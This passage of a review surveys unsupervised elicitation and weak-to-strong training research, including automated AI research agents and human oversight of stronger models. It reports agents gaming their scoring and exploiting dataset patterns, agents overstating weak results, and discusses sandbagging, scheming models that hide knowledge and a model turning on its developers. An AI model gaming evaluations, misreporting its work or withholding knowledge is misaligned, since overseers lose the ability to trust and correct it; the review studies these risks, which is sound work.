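These gains did not come from averaging. Judging one item at a time, the Llama base models scored 48% on GSM8K-verification, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA, and repeated votes on one item can't improve a judge that is right only half the time. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues also found that the search often got stuck on a poor set of labels when it started with zero-shot verdicts or random labels for every item. Starting with a handful of random labels worked better because they show the model what sort of task it faces without introducing hundreds of wrong labels.

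Accuracy was not the only thing that made the labels useful. When Wen and colleagues added random mistakes to correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, models learned less from them than from ICM's labels. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when they used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as a country's people or a political party's supporters. With ICM's labels as examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted 71.7% of national opinions correctly, compared with 71.2% with real survey answers. With equally accurate but less coherent labels, it scored about eight points lower, no better than with no examples.

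This may seem to conflict with the earlier finding that random errors do less harm than systematic ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, most of ICM's mistakes are ones the model would have made anyway, so repeating them does little harm. Random mistakes make it harder for the model to infer what the examples have in common, and a prompt with only a hundred or so examples may have too few for them to average out.

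*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applied ICM to moral judgements, using four base models. On one benchmark, ICM's labels matched people's everyday moral verdicts at least 81% of the time. On another, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. These figures measure agreement with the people who labelled the benchmarks, so they can't show that ICM gives better moral answers than people do.

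### A chat assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They changed the method because a prompt can't hold thousands of long conversations. They split 5,000 comparisons of replies into parts, finetuned the model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the remaining part. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was most confident about. This version does start from the model's own judgements on every item, so starting that way doesn't always fail.

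A reward model was trained on the labels, and an assistant was then trained against it with reinforcement learning. A second assistant was trained the same way on high-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they may differ from the ratings people would have given.

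ICM did better in an earlier version of the experiment. A post announcing it, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describes an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku that beat its human-supervised counterpart. The reward model results changed similarly between Haiku and the more capable Sonnet. With 5,000 comparisons, ICM did slightly better than human labels for Haiku but worse for Sonnet, which learned things from human labels that ICM had not elicited. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at the task. ICM did worse relative to human labels with the more capable model here, although neither model was superhuman at most of what the tests measured.

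### Which ingredients matter

ICM combines several ideas, but simpler methods get most of the benefit. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas separately on the same datasets. Just putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples.

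Two other techniques, bootstrapping and enforcing logical consistency between rounds, helped most. Bootstrapping here means using the model's answers from one round as the examples in the next round's prompt. Together, the two techniques recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% with finetuning. This simple method never calculates mutual predictability, but it may increase it indirectly, since the model chooses each new label in light of earlier ones.

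Wen and colleagues had instead concluded that mutual predictability is the most important part of ICM, and that consistency mainly prevents useless solutions such as labelling everything "true". When they removed the consistency rules, ICM produced such solutions almost every time on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA. Both groups' results are compatible with the view that labels need to influence each other but the compute-heavy score may not be necessary. ICM took hours to label 256 items with Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

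Shrivastava and colleagues also found reasons to doubt some of the original figures:

- They could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code and the same settings. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished 256 items. Other researchers told them of similar problems.
- The original prompts ended with a stray space, which makes a Llama model expect a number. Removing it improved zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with random examples more, so part of ICM's apparent gain may have come from a handicapped baseline.
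- On author gender, zero-shot accuracy was about 75% in their tests, not 65%, and correct labels gave about 78%. The model was far better than the human annotators before anyone applied ICM.
- On TruthfulQA, the consistency rules were based on the correct labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and its proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, and the rules force them to share one label. If the model is sure about London, it gets Saint Petersburg right for free.

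The last point matters because ICM supposedly uses no correct answers. Wen and colleagues found their results suspiciously good, so they reran the method on a copy of the data without labels. That check may have missed information left in how the answers were grouped.

The near-equality with correct labels also depends on the datasets being small. Training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 more points with about 30,000 examples than with 2,000. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing from the extra examples, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think larger training runs teach the model something new, which coherence can't do, but they did not test ICM at that size.

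### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log-probability that a model gives to the whole set, taking the answers one at a time:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(\text{answer } n \mid \text{answers } 1 \text{ to } n-1)$$

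The negative of this quantity is the number of bits needed to write down the answers using the most efficient code based on the model's probabilities. A coherent set takes fewer bits because each answer makes the next more predictable.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% never use it. Half of that 70% put mustard on their burgers and, independently, half dip their fries in ketchup. The rest use something else in each case. Taken separately, mustard is more common than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But only 17.5% of people choose mustard and ketchup together. Describing that pair takes 2.5 bits, while mayonnaise on both takes 1.7 and is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, although picking the most popular sauce for each food separately would give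 mustard and ketchup.

In machine learning, favouring short descriptions is a form of regularisation, penalising complicated solutions so that a model doesn't fit chance patterns in its data. If a set of answers does well on $N$ questions with known answers, its accuracy on other questions is likely to be similar, within a margin that grows roughly with $\sqrt{\text{bits}/N}$, where "bits" is the length of the set's description. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best model to base the descriptions on is the one closest to the process that generates the correct answers, and argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that process. They also show that debate and bootstrapping are, at least approximately, ways to increase coherence.

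In this proof, "best" refers only to the guaranteed minimum accuracy in very unlikely bad cases, and only among methods that penalise description length. The proof also assumes some labelled examples. To explain why coherence works without any, Qiu and colleagues treat pretraining as having supplied them, which is a conjecture. On this account, the method depends on the pretraining text being right about the task, because a mistake that people make consistently in writing will also have a short description.

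ICM maximises a slightly different quantity, because it predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Suppose only 2% of people used mayonnaise on both foods, and nobody used it on just one. Each of the two answers would still predict the other perfectly, so their mutual predictability would be the highest possible. But describing the pair would take 5.6 bits, compared with 2 for mustard and ketchup. ICM can therefore favour answers that predict each other well but are improbable together.

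The experiments behind the theory are preliminary. In one, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. Peak accuracy in each run averaged 46%, typically around the twentieth round, so many runs got worse afterwards. Some of that peak is luck, because it is the best of 40 rounds, but Qiu and colleagues also saw answers become unnatural after too much optimisation. Choosing the best round to stop at would require correct answers to check the model's answers against.

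### Coherent labels for the wrong concept

Searching for coherent labels can only find a concept that the model already uses and has some reason to apply. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems. They defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels that followed the sun rule would have been easy to predict from one another, but nothing in the task pointed the search towards that rule, so the concept had low salience in the sense used earlier. More searching would not have solved this problem, though a one-sentence instruction would have.

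Guessing is a fairly harmless failure because anyone who checks a few labels will notice it. Labels that coherently follow a different concept are harder to spot. In the running example of two answers to a programming question, labels that always favour the longer and better organised answer are consistent with each other and very easy to predict.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to provoke such failures. They didn't run ICM, but tested bootstrapping and several kinds of probe, including Contrast-Consistent Search. When they added a character who agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The drop seems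 to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

Clear instructions often didn't help. For one set of political statements, the prompt was to judge whether each was factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. However, bootstrapping resisted a similar confusion between sexually explicit and toxic comments.

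Many benchmarks also contain about as many true items as false ones, unlike much real data. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could tell safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. When given one safe and one malicious command, no method that relied on those sets ranked the safe one higher more than 75% of the time. A probe trained with correct labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter version. In another test, the methods' predictions were about as confident for political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as for mathematics.

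Combining many probes, or mixing unsupervised training with labels from an easier task, reduced some of these failures but didn't reliably prevent any of them. Training also gives no sign that a method has found the wrong concept, so if nobody can label the real task, the method may look successful until it does serious damage.

Adding some human labels can make labelling by coherence more reliable. In Mahbub and colleagues' study of group opinions, ICM brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made predictions for Brazil worse, possibly because the model's training data included too little that represents these populations. They therefore asked for human labels on the questions that were hardest to settle from the model's other answers. This improved predictions more than the same number of labels on arbitrary questions. But because this method directs people to the items the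 model is unsure about, it may not reveal that a model has sorted statements by political leaning instead of truth, since those labels may fit together so well that few of them look uncertain.

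## AI agents searching for better weak-to-strong methods

People devised all the training methods described so far. Software can test a method on a public dataset, since this takes only a finetuning run and a PGR calculation. AI agents, models that work through long tasks by writing and running code, can therefore propose a method, score it and use the result to decide what to try next. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that nine agents had done this with far better results than two of its researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details.

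### The task and the human baseline

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters), and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion). Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap between the two models was large, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each finetuning run took under two hours. They built three datasets, each with a second test set that differed from the training data.

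| Dataset | What the model judges | Training data and similar test items | Less familiar test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME, an American school competition |
| Code | Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

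The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data. One method trained the student on all the weak labels, and another only on those the supervisor was confident about. A third relied on the strong model's own zero-shot judgements. The fourth used reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that would help the supervisor judge. Wen and colleagues also tested a zero-shot prompt that Anthropic had optimised for its own base models. The researchers' best PGR was 0.23.

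The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated workspace, the baseline code, a forum for sharing findings and a place to exchange code. A separate server kept the correct labels and returned a PGR whenever an agent submitted predictions. After five more days, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. The agents had worked for 800 hours in total. Running them and training the models cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

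The agents had several advantages over the two researchers. Even if both researchers worked eight hours a day for the whole week, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and began with the researchers' code. The experiment shows that $18,000 of automated search can greatly improve on a week of human tuning, but it didn't test what two people could achieve with the same budget and freedom.

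People also influenced the search more than the word "automated" suggests. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using the model's internals or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, particularly training the student on its own predictions, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human baseline. More detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed workflow, produced worse results than letting agents plan their own work, because the agents started full training runs before using small tests to check whether an idea was sound. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) calls setting the direction the only meaningful role a human played, though people also chose the problem and the way to score it.

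### Correcting weak labels with zero-shot judgements

One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, combines weak-to-strong training with pooling many zero-shot judgements, and reached a PGR of 0.78. It treats the strong model's zero-shot judgements as a prior, an estimate of which answer is better before taking the weak label into account. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on that item and uses Bayes' rule to calculate a corrected label.

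The earlier question about an application that loses data has one short, correct answer and one long, wrong one. The untrained strong model compares the two answers six times, using each of three prompts with the answers in both orders. Each time, the method records the log-odds the model assigns to the short answer. The numbers here are invented.

| Prompt | Short answer listed first | Short answer listed second |
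|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The model leans towards whichever answer comes first, but averaging over both orders cancels this bias. The average is 1.0, which corresponds to odds of 2.72 to 1, so the prior gives the short answer a 73% chance of being better.

The weak supervisor prefers the long answer. How much this should count depends on two error rates. Suppose that, on items like this one, the supervisor picks the long answer 75% of the time when it really is better, and 45% of the time when the short one is better. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the short answer become

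$$2.72 \times \frac{0.45}{0.75} = 1.63$$

or a probability of 62%. Plain finetuning would have pushed the student towards the long answer, but the corrected label leans slightly towards the short one.

The outcome would have changed if the supervisor had been more reliable and picked the long answer only 15% of the time when the short one was better. The odds would then be 0.54 to 1, and the corrected label would give the long answer a probability of 65%. A supervisor that picked the long answer equally often in both cases would provide no information, so the probability would stay at 73%.

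The standard latent-label model gives each judge fixed error rates, whereas here they vary from item to item. The method predicts them from four features: the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average log-odds, how much its six judgements vary, and whether it agrees with the supervisor. It has no correct answers to learn from, so it looks for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable. If $\pi$ is the prior probability that answer A is better, then

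$$P(\text{supervisor picks A}) = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

where $s$ is the chance that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and $f$ is the chance that it picks A when B is better. Suppose the supervisor picks A on 70% of the items where the prior for A is 90%, and on 30% of those where the prior is 10%. If the same error rates apply to both groups, the only values that fit are $s = 0.75$ and $f = 0.25$.

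The method then sharpens the high-confidence labels, softens the others and trains the student on the resulting labels. Because the student's predictions are now better than the base model's zero-shot judgements, the method uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the error rates and the labels, then trains the student again. It does two such rounds of expectation-maximisation. After that, the student answers new questions without the error model.

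The corrected probabilities do not strictly follow Bayes' rule, because the error model is supposed to explain the weak label but uses agreement with the strong model as an input, and that agreement already depends on the label. A more serious problem arises if the supervisor and the strong model share a bias. If the strong model's zero-shot judgements had favoured the long answer by the same margin, the prior for the short answer would have been 27%, and the supervisor's vote would have reduced it to 18%. The method would then have trained the student towards the wrong answer with more confidence than either source justified.

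### Rewarding consistency and selecting labels

Another method reached 0.93 by using the strong model's internal consistency. It begins with Contrast-Consistent Search, training a probe on each layer of the model and keeping the probe with the lowest loss. The probe sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is correct, so the method chooses the assignment that agrees with most of the weak labels.

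The probe's predictions then determine how often each weak label appears in training. If the probe and the supervisor agree, the label's weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, the weight is very small, since at least one of them must be wrong. The student trains for one pass over the reweighted data.

In the final stage, the method makes small random changes to some of the student's parameters and moves those parameters in whichever direction improves the student's score on 200 unlabelled comparisons. The score rewards confident answers that don't depend on the order of the replies. Suppose the student gives reply A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 85% when it comes second. Its consistency is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and its confidence is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, for a score of 0.76. If the second figure were 10%, because the student favoured whichever reply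 came first, the score would be 0.16. The method trains sixteen students this way and averages their predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

This last stage would reward a student that always preferred the longer reply just as much, so it relies on the weak labels having already moved the student towards the right concept.

A third method, Overlap Density, reached 0.75 by keeping only the half of the weak labels that best fit the student's representations. It favours items whose labels a simple classifier can predict from the strong model's activations, and items with many close neighbours that share their label. It also favours moderate supervisor confidence, around 89%, because very high confidence may come from a superficial shortcut and low confidence from noise. The student then trains on the selected weak labels unchanged.

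EleutherAI had tried a similar method, which used classifiers on the student's activations to drop suspicious labels and did worse than plain finetuning. The agents' version uses more signals and discards five times as many labels, but the models and data also differed, so the reason for its success is unclear.

Wen and colleagues describe Overlap Density as one of the agents' more "alien" ideas, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) had already proposed ways to find items that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The supervisor can label these items correctly using the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them and apply it where the easy one is missing.

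Some successful methods were much simpler. One trained the student on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate, and reached 0.68. The researchers' own baselines, including a method based on confident labels that they had tuned, reached at most 0.23. Such a large gain from a two-stage schedule suggests that the human baseline was some way below what familiar techniques could achieve on this dataset.

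### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues took two methods that agents had found on the chat data and applied them to mathematics and code. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not add or remove parts of the methods. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but left the student worse than its supervisor on code. It depends heavily on the strong model's zero-shot judgements, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

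Wen and colleagues also tried EM Posterior on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a dataset of comparisons between more and less helpful replies. The best configuration improved the score by only 0.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. EM Posterior had a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97, although Anthropic's summary describes the trial as a test of the agents' most effective method. The trial therefore does not show whether the 0.97 method would work at that scale.

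Wen and colleagues blame the prior, because the base model showed only slight preferences on these comparisons when they asked it to choose between reply A and reply B. In the worked example, if the strong model's average log-odds were zero, the prior would be 50%, and the supervisor's vote for the long answer would leave the short one with 37.5%. With a 50% prior, the corrected label sides with the supervisor on every item where the supervisor is thought to be better than chance, so the method can soften those labels but can't overturn them.

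They suspect that having the model answer with a single letter failed to bring out what it knew. They did not try letting it reason before answering, or measuring the probability it assigned to the text of each reply. Their explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it. More generally, they conclude that agents tend to find methods that exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, and that these methods transfer only to settings that share those features.

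### How exploitation affects the scores

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some exploited the scoring, and others inferred answers from patterns in the mathematics and code datasets without using the supervisor or the student's own knowledge. None of the researchers had predicted these strategies, and when they blocked one, the agents often found another. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers had used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit.

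Even with cheating disqualified, choosing the highest score could overstate a method's PGR. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they chose between methods using the same items that measured their success. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, but chance makes each measured PGR vary by about 0.05. The highest of the 150 will then typically exceed its true value by about 0.13. Luck this large could easily explain the difference between 0.93 and 0.97, but not the rise from 0.23.

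The less familiar test items offer only limited protection against methods that exploit patterns in the data. On mathematics and code, such methods also scored well on these items, because the harder problems contained the same patterns. The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 are more informative than the 0.97, since agents did not develop the method on the datasets used for those two scores. But a method that picks up on regularities in the data could exploit such patterns by accident, so even these scores may be somewhat too high. Wen and colleagues recommend that future searches use several kinds of data at once and test the results on completely new datasets.

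In August 2026, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used stricter rules. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test examples. They had to improve several benchmarks together, and another benchmark was hidden from them. On all ten problems, the top method also improved the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, mostly for resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The study did not use weak labels, so it supports automated search in general rather than the April methods.

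Chen and colleagues also made a broader comparison with humans, collecting ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best methods outperformed the best human idea on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed one. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. Starting agents from the human ideas made no clear difference, even when five agents each got a different one. The April agents had benefited from varied starting points, but those were vague suggestions rather than complete proposals.

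The follow-up also returned to large models, with Claude Sonnet 5 spending about 60 hours designing a training set of about 2,400 examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. The trained model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in automated audits of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 chose its data by repeatedly running the same kind of audit, so the 65% may be inflated.

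### Problems without a single score

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training partly because it is unusually easy to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have a clear criterion for success, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Raising PGR is a crisp task, but deciding whether a higher PGR reflects a better method or a quirk of the test is a fuzzy one, and people made that judgement in the April study.

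Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers firmly rejected both papers it produced. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as real findings, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The study covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. But a second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

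Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong methods could eventually narrow this difference. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it with imperfect human labels to train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as whether a research project is worth pursuing. But the agents improved quickly because a server scored every attempt against the correct labels, and nobody has correct labels for which research projects are worth pursuing.

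## What the experiments show about humans supervising stronger AI

In most of the experiments described so far, a small model stood in for a person. To conclude from them that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, one has to make several further assumptions:

- The student won't simply learn to predict its human supervisors' mistakes.
- It already knows the right answers, even when nobody has written them down.
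- Labels on questions that people can judge will guide it correctly on questions they can't.
- It isn't trying to hide what it knows.
- What it has learned is reliable enough to train other models with.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge most of these. They also assume that the first AI systems able to do alignment research are ahead of people by a manageable gap, equivalent to perhaps 10,000 times as much pretraining. Their experiment covered gaps of up to ten million times. But Jan Leike, in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, calls 10,000 a rough guess, partly because models' strengths differ so much from people's. For example, GPT-4 would have beaten anyone at trivia but lost to most educated people at arithmetic.

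### Predicting human mistakes

A model trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned to predict what people say, including their mistakes. The student models in the original experiment had not been pretrained on their small supervisors' output, so Burns and colleagues warn that the results may overstate how well human supervision would work.

Burns and colleagues used artificial supervisors to test how much this matters. A mid-sized model turned science questions into lists of numbers, and each supervisor could use only the first part of each list. The student could use the whole list, so it could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. They then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was as inaccurate as the supervisor's labels. A student trained on these became far more accurate than its labels. They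 also added random flips to the labels of an easily copied supervisor. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had learned the supervisor's systematic mistakes but not the random ones.

Human labels contain both nearly random errors, such as a tired annotator's slips, and errors that follow a simple rule, such as a preference for long, polished answers. In another test, Burns and colleagues put the wrong labels on the longest questions, and student models learned these mistakes much faster than they learned the mistakes in a small model's labels.

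This limits how much human error can be corrected by combining judgements. Pooling many people's labels removes the slips, most of which the student would have ignored anyway, but leaves the shared preferences, which the student will learn. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, trained several small GPT-2 models to recognise unsafe requests and combined their votes. The combined supervisor scored 73.1%, against 72.5% for a single model, and the student's score rose from 75.0% to 75.4%, with a ceiling of 86.3%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) fell slightly, from 0.181 to 0.174, because the supervisor had improved more than the student. The small models had trained on random samples of the same data, so they probably shared most of their mistakes.

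A more direct test would use people who know less than the model. Burns and colleagues suggest having primary-school children supervise the strongest available models. Adults would know the right answers, so researchers could still calculate PGR.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The students in the original experiment had another advantage, because their pretraining data very probably contained science questions like those in the benchmarks, along with answers that people had written. A system that has learned something no person knows, for instance through reinforcement learning, would have no such examples. Burns and colleagues expect that kind of knowledge to be harder to elicit.

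Their side experiment with images is somewhat reassuring because the students that outperformed AlexNet had learned from photographs without category labels, so weak labels can draw out a distinction that nobody had taught the student. But people chose those categories and can easily recognise most of them, so the experiment leaves open whether weak labels can elicit concepts beyond human understanding. It also doesn't settle Demski's doubt about exceeding the best human performance.

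Panels of prompted judges may depend on existing human answers even more than trained students do. Burns and colleagues point out that prompting encourages a model to predict what people would write, whereas finetuning encourages it to use what it knows, regardless of how it learned it. If the answer most people accept is wrong, every judge on the panel may give that same answer.

### From easy questions to hard ones

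People can label many questions accurately, but not the hardest ones. Developers could avoid most wrong labels by training a model only on questions people can judge, but what the model learns would then have to carry over to harder questions.

Burns and colleagues finetuned chess models on easy puzzles with correct solutions. The models then solved more puzzles overall, including some well above the difficulty they had trained on. But on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Wrong labels can't explain this, because all the training solutions were correct. Results were more encouraging on the language benchmarks, where large models trained on easy examples often did well.

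Ansh suggests training on subjects that are as hard as the ones developers care about but easier to check. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as AI safety research, but people have worked on it for longer and can judge the results better. Ansh expects models to generalise more easily from one hard subject to another than from easy questions to hard ones. Developers could also use such subjects to test a supervision method on the model they plan to deploy.

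Combining several people's judgements somewhat extends what humans can supervise, because a group can reliably label questions that one person would often get wrong. The method fails on questions where each person is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Is it an alignment technique?

Researchers disagree about what weak-to-strong generalisation is, partly because the name is used for an experiment, a result and a set of training methods.

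On one view, weak-to-strong generalisation is a model of the oversight problem. Burns and colleagues introduced their experiment as an analogy, in which the small supervisor stands in for a person and would not be part of the final system. On this view, the term refers to a result, a student outperforming its supervisor, rather than a method developers can apply. The result comes from plain finetuning, which developers would have done anyway.

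Others treat weak-to-strong generalisation as a technique. The confidence loss, bootstrapping and label filtering are procedures a developer can apply. Burns and colleagues list weak-to-strong techniques beside RLHF and scalable oversight as ways to align the first model capable of alignment research. In a talk shortly before the paper appeared, Burns called the work a new research direction for solving alignment. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) also lists it as a research agenda, estimates that 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on it, and classes its target as the "average case".

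Weak labels can indicate which concept a supervisor has in mind, even if they add no knowledge. This may answer sceptics who ask why a strong model that isn't deceptive would need a weak model's labels when it could label the data itself. In the poem experiment with Internal Coherence Maximization, for example, the model had no way to determine what the researchers meant by "better".

The whole subject can also be seen as capability research, since PGR measures accuracy, chess puzzles involve no human values, and a company could use the same methods to improve a product with cheap labels. Demski understands this reading but replies that the method is especially relevant where accurate labels are scarce, as they clearly are for human values. However, solving weak-to-strong generalisation would not necessarily solve alignment.

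Ye and colleagues chose tasks closer to alignment for this reason. In one task, the average toxicity score was 0.259 for the weak supervisor's text, 0.222 for the student's and 0.200 for the ceiling model's. The usual formula gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.63, but the paper reports 0.373, which is the share of the gap that remained.

These readings are largely compatible. The experiment models a problem, some of the training methods are techniques, and whether they help with alignment depends on the concept the labels convey. But calling them "alignment techniques" overstates what researchers have achieved so far. A usable technique would have to specify who labels which examples and how developers would notice that the training had failed. Demski also reports that one of the original paper's authors had not been working on the method because it sometimes doesn't work.

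### The leap of faith

Researchers can check a student's answers only where they can establish the truth. When they rely on the student for other questions, they take what Leike calls a "leap of faith on generalization". They may have good results from other subjects and be able to run an extremely expensive evaluation in a few cases, but they can't check the rest. Leike adds that a superhuman model would probably recognise this situation, and that this would be a natural moment for it to turn on its developers.

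Leike would rather not take this leap, and proposes using weak-to-strong training and scalable oversight to check each other, so that a model is checked with a different method from the one used to train it. Developers could train their main model with scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a separate reward model that learned from human labels through weak-to-strong training. Or they could train the main model with that reward model, then have it help people search for problems in its own behaviour.

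The two approaches can also work in sequence, as in the proposal to train a strong model on human verdicts about debates. Leike also suggests using scalable oversight wherever it works and relying on generalisation elsewhere, such as on tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

These are examples of a broader strategy of checking a model's claims for consistency. Developers can ask the same question in different ways, compare the answer to a question with the answers to its parts, or compare the model's claims with what they understand of its internal workings. A model that passes every check either tells the truth or is, in Leike's words, "an incredibly consistent liar". Each added check makes it harder to lie successfully, and the aim is to make it too hard for even the best models.

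Such checks add more if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two checks passes 20% of faulty models. If their failures are independent, only 4% of faulty models pass both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.42, about 11% do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that average correlation between leading AI judges from different providers. Leike's two approaches could fail together if both rely on labels from people who prefer the same long, wrong answers.

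Combining many judgements has the same problem. A panel may give a better verdict than one judge, but if nobody can answer the question, people can't check the panel's verdict any better than they could check the judge's.

### Models that withhold what they know

Burns and colleagues assume that a base model, however intelligent, has no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive its developers. If this is wrong, weak labels offer little protection. A student that gave exactly the answers its supervisor would give, mistakes included, would match the labels perfectly and have a PGR of zero, the same as a student that was no more capable than its supervisor.

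Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* contrasts deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, with optimising a reward too hard. An over-optimised model scores better than a well-behaved model would, so developers may find the fault by examining its work more carefully. A sandbagging model does worse than it could, and its answers may look like ordinary ignorance. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) have begun to study this problem in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using models trained to withhold knowledge that an overseer can't check. The methods they tried for recovering that knowledge included weak-to-strong training.

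Ansh recommends testing supervision methods under two separate assumptions. The first is that the model is cooperative, in which case researchers can hide the correct answers to a task and see how well a method does without them. The second is that the model is scheming, meaning it secretly works against its developers. In that case, one team should train a model to undermine the method, and a second team should try to get good results from that model anyway. Ansh thinks the second test may be too harsh on methods that read a model's internal activations, because the first team can shape those activations in ways a real scheming model probably couldn't. But Ansh sees no clear way to become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on a scheming model.

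A panel of judges helps only if at least one member knows enough to notice what is missing. If only one does, a majority vote would overrule that member, so developers would need to investigate even a single objection.

### Optimising against a weakly supervised reward model

Using the student as a reward model is a much harder test than measuring its PGR, because another model then trains to get high scores from it. Lambert describes reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising during training but the answers eventually get worse. Burns et al. and Leike both said in 2023 that they had not yet studied this in reward models trained on weak labels.

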